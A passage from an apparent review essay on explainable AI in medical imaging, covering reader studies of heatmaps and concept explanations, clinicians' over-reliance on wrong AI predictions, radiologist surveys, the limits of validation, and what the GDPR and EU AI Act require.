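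The radiologists always read the images without the map first, so when they saw the heatmap, they were also seeing the image for a second time. The paper reports no condition in which they saw the AI's prediction without a map. This is a serious omission because the network was 99.5% accurate in testing. If the map revealed the network's prediction, a radiologist could have reached nearly perfect accuracy by following that prediction, without learning anything from the highlighted region.

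The sample is also effectively smaller than 912 images. These appear to be the study's test set, which came from only 24 patients, and images from one patient resemble each other. With three readers, the study would have a high risk of bias under the rules of Ud Din and colleagues. It is reasonable evidence that AI support with maps can help radiologists find lung cancer, but not that the maps were responsible. Because the AI was almost never wrong, the study also can't show how doctors respond to its errors.

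### When the AI is wrong

One of the main reasons to show clinicians an explanation is to help them catch the AI's errors, but only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations do this, and the results were discouraging. In a study by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time across all the types of explanation they saw, even though the test included cases chosen because the AI was wrong.

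Concept-based explanations don't necessarily stop clinicians from trusting incorrect predictions. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) explained an AI's predictions to six clinicians using prototypes and scores for named attributes. The explanations made the clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result in their section on attribution methods, but it is a warning about concepts and examples.

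The closest thing to a direct test of combined explanations is a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), who collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Some explanations were heatmaps alone, and others added numerical attributes. Neither kind reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. The review left this experiment out of its main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. Since the explanations didn't depend on how well an algorithm worked, the experiment is a fairly good test of the format, though a poor test of any particular method.

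An eye-tracking study suggests one reason for such failures. Physicians have to examine an explanation to find its flaws, but those in the study paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The two positive results came from designs that made doctors compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases instead of highlighting a region. Both studies were small, with 10 and 16 readers, but the approach makes sense, because a doctor who sees only the evidence for melanoma has to think of the evidence against it without help. ExAID, the skin-lesion system, already does something similar by listing contrary findings after the word "despite".

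### What radiologists ask for

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. Many wanted both kinds of information. Among senior radiologists, 86% wanted the model to focus on relevant features, 86% wanted it to use standard terms and scoring systems, and 79% wanted heatmaps. Counterfactuals were the least popular option, at 33%, although they had done best in the experiment with non-experts.

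The senior group contained only about 14 people, so these percentages are imprecise. None of the 20 trainees chose standard terms and scores. This difference between the groups is so large that they may have understood the question differently.

Of the 46 respondents, 42 said they couldn't trust an AI without explainability. Yet most also said a model could enter their workflow without it if the model consistently performed as well as radiologists. When asked how they would evaluate a model's output, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. External validation was crucial to 78% of respondents, and 74% said the same of prospective validation, which tests a model on new patients as they arrive. These answers suggest that radiologists want explanations but would accept good evidence of performance instead.

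Explanations can also fall short of what radiologists need even when the classifier is good. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) combines two networks, one capturing the whole image and the other fine detail, to diagnose a group of muscle diseases from MRI scans. Combining them improved both the predictions and the maps, but an evaluation with seven expert radiologists still showed gaps in the maps' anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. The researchers call for explanations with more context, which a sharper heatmap alone wouldn't provide.

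Surveys of preferences are limited because doctors may well ask for an explanation that doesn't help them. In one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues rate most highly, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an AI's output better than they did.

### What validation catches, and what it misses

The second melanoma study illustrates why explanations can't replace validation. On photographs from a clinic that had supplied no training data, the explainable classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% to 76.9%, and an ordinary ResNet-50's fell from 83.6% to 77.1%. Training the network to use dermatologists' signs gave it no advantage at the new clinic, and a doctor there could not have discovered the drop by reading explanations one at a time.

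Testing on stored images isn't enough either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI with Grad-CAM maps to use while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. By contrast, a 2025 study of narrowed neck arteries at three centres reported a significant improvement with real-time explanations. Only four of the 51 studies reached this stage, and Ud Din and colleagues found almost no evidence about whether patients benefited.

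Validation can miss a shortcut that every hospital shares, such as chest drains, unless someone thinks to test untreated patients separately. Explanations can give developers that idea, as the searches for rulers and plasters did. Validation also measures performance over many patients, so it can't show whether a particular prediction is wrong. Explanations could in principle help doctors catch such errors, but the doctors in these studies rarely used them that way.

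### What the law requires

The specific rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, cover only decisions made solely by automated means, and a tool that advises a doctor usually leaves the decision to the doctor. Chanda and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they write that it requires every algorithmic decision to be interpretable by its users.

The EU's AI Act is more relevant because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent and to have human oversight that takes account of over-reliance. It doesn't require heatmaps or named concepts, so a manufacturer could probably comply by providing clear instructions, published accuracy figures and a well-designed confidence score.
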